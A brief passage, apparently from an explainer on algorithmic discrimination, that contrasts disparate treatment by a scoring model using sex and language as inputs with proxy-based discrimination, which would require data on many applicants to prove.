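In US terms, this was disparate treatment, because protected attributes were inputs to the model. The tribunal could see those inputs and how they had changed one person's score, so it didn't need to calculate an adverse impact ratio or estimate anyone's group membership. If the model had used only proxies for sex and language, the man would have needed data on many other applicants to make his case.
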